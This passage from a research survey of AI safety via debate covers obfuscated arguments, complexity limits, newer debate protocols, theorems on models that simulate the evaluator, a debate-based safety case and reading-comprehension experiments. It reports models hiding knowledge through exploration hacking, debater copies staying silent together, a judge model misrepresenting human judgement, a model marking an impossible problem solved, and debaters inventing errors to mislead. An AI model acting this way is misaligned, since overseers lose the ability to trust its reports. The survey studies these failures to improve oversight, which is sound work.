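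Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that each had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was worked out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so the experiments show that skilled people can obfuscate but not how often trained models would succeed at it.

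### The limit for debaters with limited computing power

If a judge can check each of 1,000 steps, a model trained to imitate the judge can check all of them, so nobody needs to pick 20 at random. The problem becomes serious when the complete argument is too long for even the debaters to write out. Irving and colleagues' result that debate can decide PSPACE covers such arguments, but only because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can only do what ordinary computers do in a reasonable time, people can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA.

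MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is powerful but untrustworthy, and sends Arthur a written proof $w$. Arthur has limited time and may make random choices as he checks it, such as which parts to read. Both the proof's length and Arthur's checking time can grow only as a fixed power of the question's length. A yes-or-no question is in MA if Arthur has a method of checking such that

$$
\begin{aligned}
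\text{if the answer is yes:}\quad & \Pr[\text{Arthur accepts } w] > \tfrac{2}{3} \text{ for some proof } w,\\
\text{if the answer is no:}\quad & \Pr[\text{Arthur accepts } w] < \tfrac{1}{3} \text{ for every proof } w.
\end{aligned}
$$

Arthur, the verifier in MA, can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the check and taking the majority result. Applied to debate, MA requires that somebody be able to write the whole argument in terms the judge understands. A commenter suggested that each debater write out a full argument and the other quote its weak passages. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it can't handle problems outside MA.

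That limit excludes a lot of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. Experts can keep an argument short by using concepts they may trust from long experience. Without those concepts, the argument can become so long that the expert can no longer find errors in it. In the comments, Barnes wrote that debate probably doesn't work well for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data, and pointed instead to imitative generalisation, a proposal to have models write down background knowledge that would let people make the same predictions.

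*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed obfuscated arguments among debate's unsolved problems. Theorists have since found rules that prevent such arguments from winning, but these rules also put some honest arguments at a disadvantage.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses debates in which one debater writes out a complete argument and the judge checks only the step that the other disputes. If the argument has $T$ steps, an honest debater can win with roughly $T \log T$ steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$.

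People often disagree, so another version of the rules has Alice predict how they would judge each step. Suppose she is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one study out and predicts that three-quarters of readers would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters read the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

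This version works well only if small errors in the predictions have a small effect on the final answer. If every prediction is off by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must change by at most $K\delta$, and the number of human judgements grows as $K^2$. Even with $K = 1$, the published rules require millions of judgements on a disputed step. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of judgements grows, but not as a practical procedure.

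Doubly-efficient debate only covers questions where the model can write down an argument that a patient person could check in full, which leaves out intuitive knowledge. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may exclude much of what a language model knows. During training, the model may learn a shortcut that answers a question in a few steps. An argument for the same answer, written in steps that a person could judge, might be as long as the model's entire training data.

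Alice could write far less if she used her shortcuts and unpacked only the one that Bob disputes. If her argument has 1,000 shortcuts, and each unpacks into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, she would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this allows obfuscation again, because Alice can include claims that neither debater can evaluate, and Bob doesn't know which one to dispute.

The post considers letting Bob test Alice on a similar problem whose solution he already knows. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says no, Bob produces the factor. This works only if the copy can't tell Bob's problem from a real one, and for some kinds of problem a suitable test is too hard to construct. The copy could also say that it doesn't know.

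A commenter on the post said that "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" seems to be a central kind of argument. The same commenter doubted that lies of this kind would be easy to sustain. Even a model that had learned to translate from text in a single language might be unable to easily construct a false translation that didn't soon contradict itself. This is probably the best reason for optimism about intuitive knowledge, but it is a conjecture.

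### Estimating doubt instead of locating a flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what remains. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns more the larger the error is.

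In the earlier 1,000-step argument with one flaw that neither debater can find, Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. Whichever step Alice picks is almost certainly correct, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points and Alice gains almost nothing.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are correct and Alice knows it. Bob can give the same estimates, and Alice again gains almost nothing, although her conclusion is true. These rules reject both arguments because they can't distinguish the two cases.

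For Alice to win with a true answer, her argument must be stable. Let $z$ be the list of correct verdicts on her subclaims and $f(z)$ the conclusion that follows from them. Let $z'$ be a randomly altered list in which each verdict is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every such way of altering the list,

$$\Pr[f(z') \ne f(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

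A small $\rho$ means that minor doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. For the 1,000-step argument, $\rho$ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certain to be false. If a claim is true when most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do, $\rho$ is 4.

The guarantee requires that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable. If both conditions hold on almost all questions, her answers are correct on almost all questions at equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best reply. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, as long as she splits each claim into a few subclaims at a time. He can counter false arguments whether or not they are stable, so when a question doesn't meet the conditions, the answer is rejected and a false one doesn't win. These results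 hold on average over many questions. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem caused by the paper's definition of stability.

Prover-estimator debate suits fields such as empirical science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. But Alice still can't use an intuition she is unable to break into subclaims, even if it is reliable. The judge also doesn't learn what Bob knows. In the 1,000-step example, Bob would win the same way against a true argument with the same structure, so his win isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

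### A limit on any set of rules

In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave simpler rules for the same class of problems. If Bob can't show that Alice's argument is too fragile, he challenges one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice's original answer is false, then after $d$ rounds the chance that she loses is at least

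$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, each repetition has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer, so about 3,100 repetitions would expose it 95% of the time. If Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims, checking all the subclaims at the bottom would instead take $99^5$ checks, or about 9.5 billion. This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate.

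Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that we can only learn what a person would decide by asking. To be right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, both when the claim is true and when it is false, a judge must ask at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions. For the 1,000-step argument, being right 90% of the time takes at least 800 questions, even with help from an honest Bob who doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano's problem is therefore not specific to the rules they tried.

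*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single model prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one of the paper's two main results requires that errors in a small fraction of the human judgements don't change the outcome. This requirement is a special case of their own limit on fragility, so at least in that result, arguments still need to be robust even without an opponent.

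Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Bob needs to understand only how Alice's subclaims fit together, not whether any of them is true. This is awkward for surfacing latent knowledge, because Bob was made a copy of Alice mainly so that he would know what she knows, and the strongest guarantee so far doesn't use that knowledge. Li and colleagues leave open whether better rules could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Their guarantee for an honest Alice also requires her to solve every subclaim, so it doesn't cover an answer she knows only by intuition.

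### When the debaters have to learn the judge

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues question the focus on computing power and argue that AI's advantage over people more likely lies in facts it has learned. For example, if AlphaFold appears to solve problems that are intractable in general, that is probably because it has learned something about the cases nature produces.

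They therefore treat debate as a learning problem. Questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer answers each one and exchanges arguments with a Responder, and then the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answers, and they must learn from the verdicts which arguments convince the judge.

In a small example of how this can go wrong, the same question comes up in every round and the Proposer has two arguments available. The first makes the judge announce the truth whatever the Responder says, and the second makes the judge side with whichever answer the Responder's reply supports. A Proposer that picks its answer and argument at random has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the Responder's reply then happens to support the wrong answer, the Proposer wins, has no reason to change, and repeats the mistake in every later round.

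A Responder scored on its worst-case losses has no reason to reply differently, because in the worst case it loses every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. Under that scoring, the Responder in this example always argues against the Proposer, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

Even with this scoring, opposed debaters may be wrong in half of all rounds in another example, where cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues calculate exactly how many mistakes the best strategy makes in the worst case when cooperating debaters follow fixed strategies and face a reliable judge. But the comparison assumes that both cooperating debaters want to find the correct answer. Debate training is supposed to bring this about, and Irving and colleagues made the debaters opponents because they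 could not assume it.

Occasional errors by the judge do more damage than they would in ordinary learning. In one example, cooperating debaters can expect fewer than nine mistakes in total if the judge is reliable. If the judge errs in an average of 100 out of 300 rounds, the questions and errors can fall so that every strategy averages at least 150 mistakes, which is no better than tossing a coin.

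Learned knowledge is central to this theory, but the theory doesn't give models a way to argue from tacit knowledge. It assumes that the true answer to every question has a line of argument that wins whatever the opponent says. If a model recognises the right answer but no such argument exists, the theory doesn't guarantee that debate will reach that answer.

### Spotting a flaw and describing it

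None of these theorems shows how often real models notice errors they can't explain. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained each of five models to answer questions, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and write a critique describing a flaw. Because each model learned all three tasks, its critiques could in principle draw on whatever it used to judge answers.

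To compare these abilities, the researchers had a model write two answers to a question. In one test, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model critiqued each answer, a person (or a program, on artificial tasks) checked the critiques, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious confirmed flaw. If choosing by the model's ratings gives better answers than choosing by its critiques, the model can apparently tell that an answer is poor without being able to say why. This difference is part of what Saunders and colleagues call the generator-discriminator-critique gap.

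They found such a difference when models summarised passages of text and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a set of true-or-false values has to satisfy every clause in a list. A 3-SAT critique had to name a clause that failed, so a model that detected a failure but couldn't name the clause was much like Bob facing an obfuscated argument. On six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, choosing answers by critique worked better than choosing them by rating. For summaries, the difference was about the same in more and less capable models.

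Part of the difference may not reflect hidden knowledge of a flaw. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes, without having noticed any particular mistake. The models' critiques were still useful. When people looked for a flaw that someone had deliberately hidden in a summary, they found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

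These results describe models from 2022, which had learned only by imitating human examples. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a newer, related experiment in which researchers inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning. The models sometimes reached the correct answer anyway, without mentioning the mistake or how they had corrected it. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations that corresponded to this silent correction, and they could control how well the models detected errors by adjusting it. This is good evidence that a model can detect an error without reporting it, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have described the error if asked.

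In other cases a model has clearly put what it knows into words. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models that reason in writing before they answer, using recommendation tasks with faulty premises. In 27% of the responses whose reasoning identified the faulty premise, the final answer didn't mention it. The figure ranged from 12% to 73% depending on the type of fault.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) gives an example from structural engineering. A beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. Calculation shows that one end lifts off the bed, but the problem includes a gauge reading that contradicts this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported that it couldn't solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but still marked the problem as solved. Claude Haiku 4.5 simply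 based its answer on the faulty reading.

Debate is more likely to surface omissions like these than tacit knowledge. If a model can describe a flaw in its reasoning, a second copy of the model can probably describe it to a judge, provided its training has given it a reason to.

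## Why debate training may still leave a model silent

Even if every argument in a debate were short enough for the judge to check, a model trained on such debates might not say what it knows. It could learn to report whatever a well-informed judge would conclude, which would match its own beliefs only as long as the judge could understand what the model knows. Or both debaters, being copies of one model, could leave out the same fact, so the judge would never hear an argument about it.

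### Teaching the judge more

Christiano and colleagues explore the problem of the well-informed judge through a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker" describes a world in which the method would fail. One coherent case is enough, and the breaker doesn't have to show that it is likely, because the aim is a method that works however capable models become.

The builder first suggests taking labels from a human operator who knows more than an ordinary observer, because the operator runs the SmartVault, deliberately tampers with it and records what happened. Suppose a person could find 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that any of them was exploited and concludes that all is well. Training penalises a reporter that imitates the observer,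 because it gets this case wrong.

The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all 100. This reporter reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts, so it agrees with the operator. But it would miss an attack based on physics that no person understands, such as a way to corrupt memory chips under seemingly harmless conditions.

The builder then brings in debate. AI assistants trained by debate or a similar method teach the operator the missing physics, and the operator stages attacks that use it. Christiano and colleagues assume the best case, in which the assistants honestly explain as much as they can in the time available.

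The breaker answers that the operator and the predictor acquire knowledge in different ways, which need not take the same amount of computation. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small corrections, gave the predictor its knowledge because that knowledge improved its predictions. The operator has to acquire the same knowledge through arguments and experiments. If explaining all of it took ten times as much computation as training the predictor, a developer with only a little extra computation would have to stop early. A reporter could then learn to give the best answer based on what people understood at that point. All its training answers would look right to the operator and the assistants, but its answers would still omit an attack that relied on the unexplained knowledge.

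This counterexample depends on computation being tightly limited. Christiano and colleagues accept a solution only if it needs at most slightly more computation than training the model without it. If developers could use far more, explanation might catch up.

The builder's last attempt is imitative generalisation, which searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. The breaker points out that the best picture may contain no diamonds or robbers, and people then couldn't use it to label anything they care about. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better training data is not enough, and that something else in the training must favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

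Even so, debate would achieve a lot. The vault's owners would hear about every theft that a person with good assistants could understand. The model would stay silent only about what can't be explained to such a person, although a capable AI looking for plans that pass inspection might well find plans of that kind.

### What feedback on answers cannot settle

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. As before, $Y$ is the fact in question and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the model observes. Let $D$ be the model's answer and $E$ the answer that the evaluator thinks is right. The model earns 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, in some training situation,

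$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \;\ne\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D).$$

In words, the best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from the best guess about what is true.

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all the training situations is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between the models that earn the highest possible reward, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

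Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels. Suppose there are 1,000 pieces and the engineer labels all of them correctly. An honest model and one that imitates the engineer both score 1,000. Both models are later given 100 pieces with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest model labels all 100 incorrect and the imitator labels all 100 correct, but nothing in training distinguished the two models (Theorem 5.2).

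Suppose 50 of the training pieces contain a kind of timing bug that the engineer always misses. The honest model scores 950 and the imitator still scores 1,000, so training favours the imitator, as in Theorem 5.1. If the engineer mislabels 50 pieces at random instead, no model can predict which ones. A model then predicts the labels best by giving its best guess about the code, so honesty scores as well as any other policy.

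Both theorems assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so neither addresses the problem of alien concepts. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that there is a single decision, that the best policy depends on circumstances, and that the answer does not affect the reward through any other variable. Theorem 5.2 shows only that a bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is.

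Friedl and colleagues don't discuss debate, but the judge's verdict is the natural counterpart of $E$. Theorem 5.1 does not apply directly, because in a debate the answer affects the transcript, the transcript affects the verdict, and two players make several decisions. However, the proof uses the extra assumptions mainly to establish what the model believes. The part about incentives still holds in a modified form. If the judge predictably sides with a false answer even after hearing the best case against it, a model trained to win will give that answer. The answer is dishonest where separate evidence shows that the model knows it is false.

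Debate can still make such cases rarer. In the code example, an opponent could point to the line with the timing bug, and the engineer might recognise it. If that reduced the 50 predictable mistakes to 5, the honest model would score 995. The imitator, which now predicts what the engineer will say after the debate, would still score 1,000.

Theorem 5.2 carries over more easily. Its proof needs only two goals that call for the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour somewhere else, and it doesn't assume that the answer has no side effects. In debate, the two goals are to give the answer the model believes and to give the answer the judge would accept after a debate. If the judge always reaches the truth in training, a model with either goal wins equally often, and an opponent that sees only its words can't tell which goal it has. So the same reasoning seems to apply to any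 debate training that scores models only on verdicts, as long as the judge would be wrong somewhere outside the training situations.

One way to limit the damage is to continue the debates after training. Friedl and colleagues compare eliciting knowledge with mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people benefit from being honest. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner receives the object. A chatbot in everyday use usually gets nothing for an honest answer, so its honesty depends on its training. If developers kept holding debates about its answers and training it on the verdicts, it would still have an incentive to satisfy the judge, but it would gain no reason to report what the judge could not recognise.

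The theorems leave open two possible solutions. Training might turn out to favour honest models over simulators, or developers might give feedback that depends on more than the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing such feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings.

### When both debaters leave out the same fact

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current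 techniques. They define honesty as giving correct answers, which Friedl and colleagues call truthfulness.

Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. Agents that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debates and training continue.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

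To support the claim about wrong answers, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation that includes every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge assessing every path through them. Any fact that either debater could disclose would appear somewhere in it. A real debate follows only one path, so it reaches the same result only if a debater would raise the fact when it mattered.

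A model could stay silent despite debate training through exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy that would be well rewarded so that training cannot reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that fail to use good counterarguments because they don't want humans to know about them.

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that occurs. If a debater discloses a fact with probability $p$ in each debate, the chance that it never does so in $N$ debates is

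$$(1-p)^N.$$

A debater's silence has to be nearly perfect to survive training. Over 100,000 debates, a debater that discloses the fact once in 1,000 debates will almost certainly disclose it many times, and the reward can start to make disclosure more common. If it discloses the fact only once in a million debates, there is a 90% chance that it never does so during training, in which case the reward for disclosure has no effect.

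Both debaters can stay silent without a plan or secret signal. If earlier training taught a model to deny something, as Qwen3's did with the treatment of Uyghurs, both copies start with the same denial. A model that was deliberately hiding something would also lose nothing overall by staying silent in both roles if the two rewards always add up to 1, because its total reward would be the same whether or not one copy exposed the other.

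Repeating debates is also a weaker safeguard when both debaters stay silent about the same flaws. Buhl and colleagues would use the agent's research paper only if it passed several debates in a row. Suppose each debate has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If the misses are independent, the chance that five debates all miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. But if a debate misses the flaw because the model never mentions flaws of that kind, the other four will miss it too, and the chance stays at 20%.

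Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that Bob wasn't holding back a strong counterargument. But the further-trained Bob might also never try the argument. Developers could also sample many attempts from a trusted model and see how much reward the best one earns, or search for contexts in which the model being trained would answer differently. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain a reliable guarantee, and they strongly expect it to require new methods for looking inside models.

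Even a successful safety case would limit only the share of wrong answers. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, it could be the one about the diamond. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their main argument to settings where a few mistakes can't do much harm, and assume that every mistake is as harmful as it could be.

### Winning without disclosing anything

Even a debater that isn't trying to hide a fact can also leave it out of the transcript because another strategy wins more often. If disclosing the fact wins 80% of debates and a long, confident and empty critique wins 90%, training will favour the critique.

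Buhl and colleagues distinguish random errors by the judge, which should average out over many debates, from systematic errors, which debaters can learn to exploit. The engineer who mislabels code at random makes the first kind of error, and the one who always misses timing bugs makes the second. In a later post, Irving notes that Anthropic's research agenda also identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

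Debate training can go systematically wrong if people are mistaken about the world, or if a model trained to judge in their place is mistaken about what they would say. Buhl and colleagues worry that such a model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. A debater that disclosed what it knew might then lose for doing so, and training would teach it to stay silent.

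People are open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

A judge's average accuracy can understate the problem, because debaters influence which claims the judge has to decide. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any one of 100 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is

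$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Voudouris, Witte and Akata raised this concern in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they argue that judges must hold up in the worst case across all the claims an adversary could reach, not just on average.

The two kinds of silence call for different remedies. A better judge makes manipulation less likely to win, so debaters have more reason to disclose what they know instead. But even a perfect judge can't reward a disclosure that neither debater ever makes.

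### Stronger incentives, other opponents and juries

Defenders of debate can reply that a zero-sum reward makes silence unstable, because the first debater to reveal a decisive fact wins. The rules of Li and colleagues strengthen this reply for the problems they cover, because they make honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so neither gains by staying silent when the other does. But even when honesty earns the most reward, training can't reinforce it until a debater tries it.

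*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward can overcome an instruction to mislead. One Google DeepMind model played both Alice, who solved maths problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions, while a weaker model judged. The researchers told Alice to give wrong final answers. Early in training Alice obeyed, but sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later Alice ignored the instruction and became about as accurate as in ordinary training.

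This is encouraging, but Alice also learned to ignore the instruction when there was no opponent, so the result is largely due to the reward for convincing the judge. Reward can also override good instructions. When the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. When they told Bob to mislead a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented errors, the judge believed them, and training did not correct this. Kenton and colleagues call the instruction to mislead a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to hide something might well be harder to change than one that had only been told to.

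Another reply is to use a model from a different developer as the opponent. Such a model is less likely to share Alice's reasons for silence, but also less likely to know what Alice knows. Suppose a copy of Alice always knows the hidden fact but mentions it in 1% of debates, while an outside model knows it in 10% of cases and always mentions it. The outside model is then ten times as likely to bring it up. But if only Alice's training produced the knowledge, the outside model's chance of knowing it could be close to zero.

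Kenton and colleagues concluded from preliminary experiments that Bob needs to train alongside Alice. Alice solved maths problems no better with outside critics that did not learn during training than with no critic, and sometimes did worse. The experiments did not measure whether the critics revealed anything Alice was hiding, but they suggest that an outsider would at least have to keep learning.

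Replacing one judge with a panel reduces errors only if the panel's members make different mistakes. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of seven about 3%. If all the judges share the same bias, the error rate stays at 20% however many there are. Voudouris and colleagues predicted that majority voting would preserve shared errors, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports this result for panels of copies of one model.

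### Letting a debater read its opponent's activations

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that each debater could read the other's activations. This idea is more promising than it first appears because it is relevant to both problems.

An honest model and one that simulates the judge may give identical answers throughout training but compute them differently. In the SmartVault, only the honest model, the direct translator, relies on the predictor's representation of where the diamond is. If Bob could show the judge whether Alice had relied on that representation, the verdict would depend on more than Alice's behaviour. Training could then reward the two models differently, and Theorem 5.2 would not apply.

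Access to activations could also make outside opponents more useful. An outsider may lack Alice's knowledge, but it could look for that knowledge in her activations without sharing her reasons for hiding it. A copy of Alice gains less because it probably has the same knowledge already. If it is withholding that knowledge, finding it in Alice's activations won't give it a new reason to speak.

All this requires Bob to understand the activations, and being a copy doesn't guarantee that. A model uses its internal states to produce text, but it may not be able to explain a list of those states given to it as input. Bob would probably need training for this, and if the only reward came from the judge's verdict, Bob might learn to give persuasive explanations instead of accurate ones.

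The judge must also be able to check Bob's claims. Suppose Bob says that a pattern of activity represents a missing diamond, and Alice replies that it represents a shadow. A judge who can't test either claim may make predictable mistakes about activations, as the engineer did about timing bugs, and the debaters can learn to exploit those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues see some hope that people could recognise a correct account of a model's internal states even if they could never have worked it out themselves. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the program. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program we might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. They were not satisfied with this hope, because they wanted a procedure for recognising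 the correct match in any model and didn't have one.

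## Experiments in which the debaters can read a text and the judge cannot

Debate between models that read each other's activations is still only a proposal. Experiments have mostly tested the more basic question of whether a judge who knows less than the debaters can find the right answer by listening to them. One simple way to test this is to give the debaters a text that the judge cannot read.

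The text usually comes from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Debate researchers mainly use its science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long and obscure enough that a judge can't answer from general knowledge. They pick questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that people with unlimited time got right. They keep two of the four possible answers, the right one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting.

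Each debater defends one of the two answers. In the standard version, the debaters read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, the answers, the debaters' arguments and any passages they quote. A judge who learned nothing from the debate would answer correctly about half the time.

A debater could easily make up a passage, so the quotations need checking. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a program that checks whether each quotation matches the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program marks matching quotations as verified, and the judge is told to trust only those. This makes the judge less likely to believe invented details without making true ones harder to believe.

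In experiments by Khan and colleagues, a model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the text, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Checking quotes against the text can't stop a debater from quoting selectively or misdescribing what a passage means, and arguments give it the opportunity to do so.

### Arguments that added nothing to the quotations

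The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and was supported by one to three passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges could look through the story for only 90 seconds. They alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with both writers' chosen passages, and the story with the passages and the arguments.

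The passages made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement. On the roughly half of questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

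The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so perhaps the judges needed to read replies. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this. Ten hired writers rebutted the original arguments, and 16 selected judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. After reading both rounds of arguments, the judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% and undecided otherwise. With only the quoted passages and limited access to the story, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The differences were not statistically significant, and when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same in both conditions.

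Poor writing does not obviously explain the result, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. Even the judges who saw no arguments saw passages chosen by both sides, so the experiments tested what arguments add to evidence. They provide little information about whether an opponent can bring out evidence that a single adviser would leave out.

### An opponent against a single adviser

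*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story from the judge completely and compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who has a 50% chance of being assigned to argue for the wrong answer. Consultants had twice as much space per round as each debater, so the judge could see the same amount of argument and quotation in both conditions. The 19 participants, who took turns as experts and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

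The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. At the end, the judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% immediately scores $-1$. After two extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure scores about $-0.25$ if right and $-3.42$ if wrong. Bluffing is therefore costly, and judges get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe.

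Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The debates were also shorter and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Scores averaged $-0.89$ for debates and $-1.24$ for consultancies, so judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start than by questioning a consultant.

Debate also improved calibration, which is how well a judge's confidence matches their accuracy. The average mismatch was 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. But when judges in debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

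Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. This is the closest the QuALITY research comes to surfacing withheld knowledge. A dishonest consultant knows about an inconvenient passage and avoids it, and the judge doesn't know to ask for it, but in a debate the opponent can quote it.

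When GPT-4 played the experts, this advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The model quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending false answers, so adding an opponent helped little. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

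### Models that argue more persuasively

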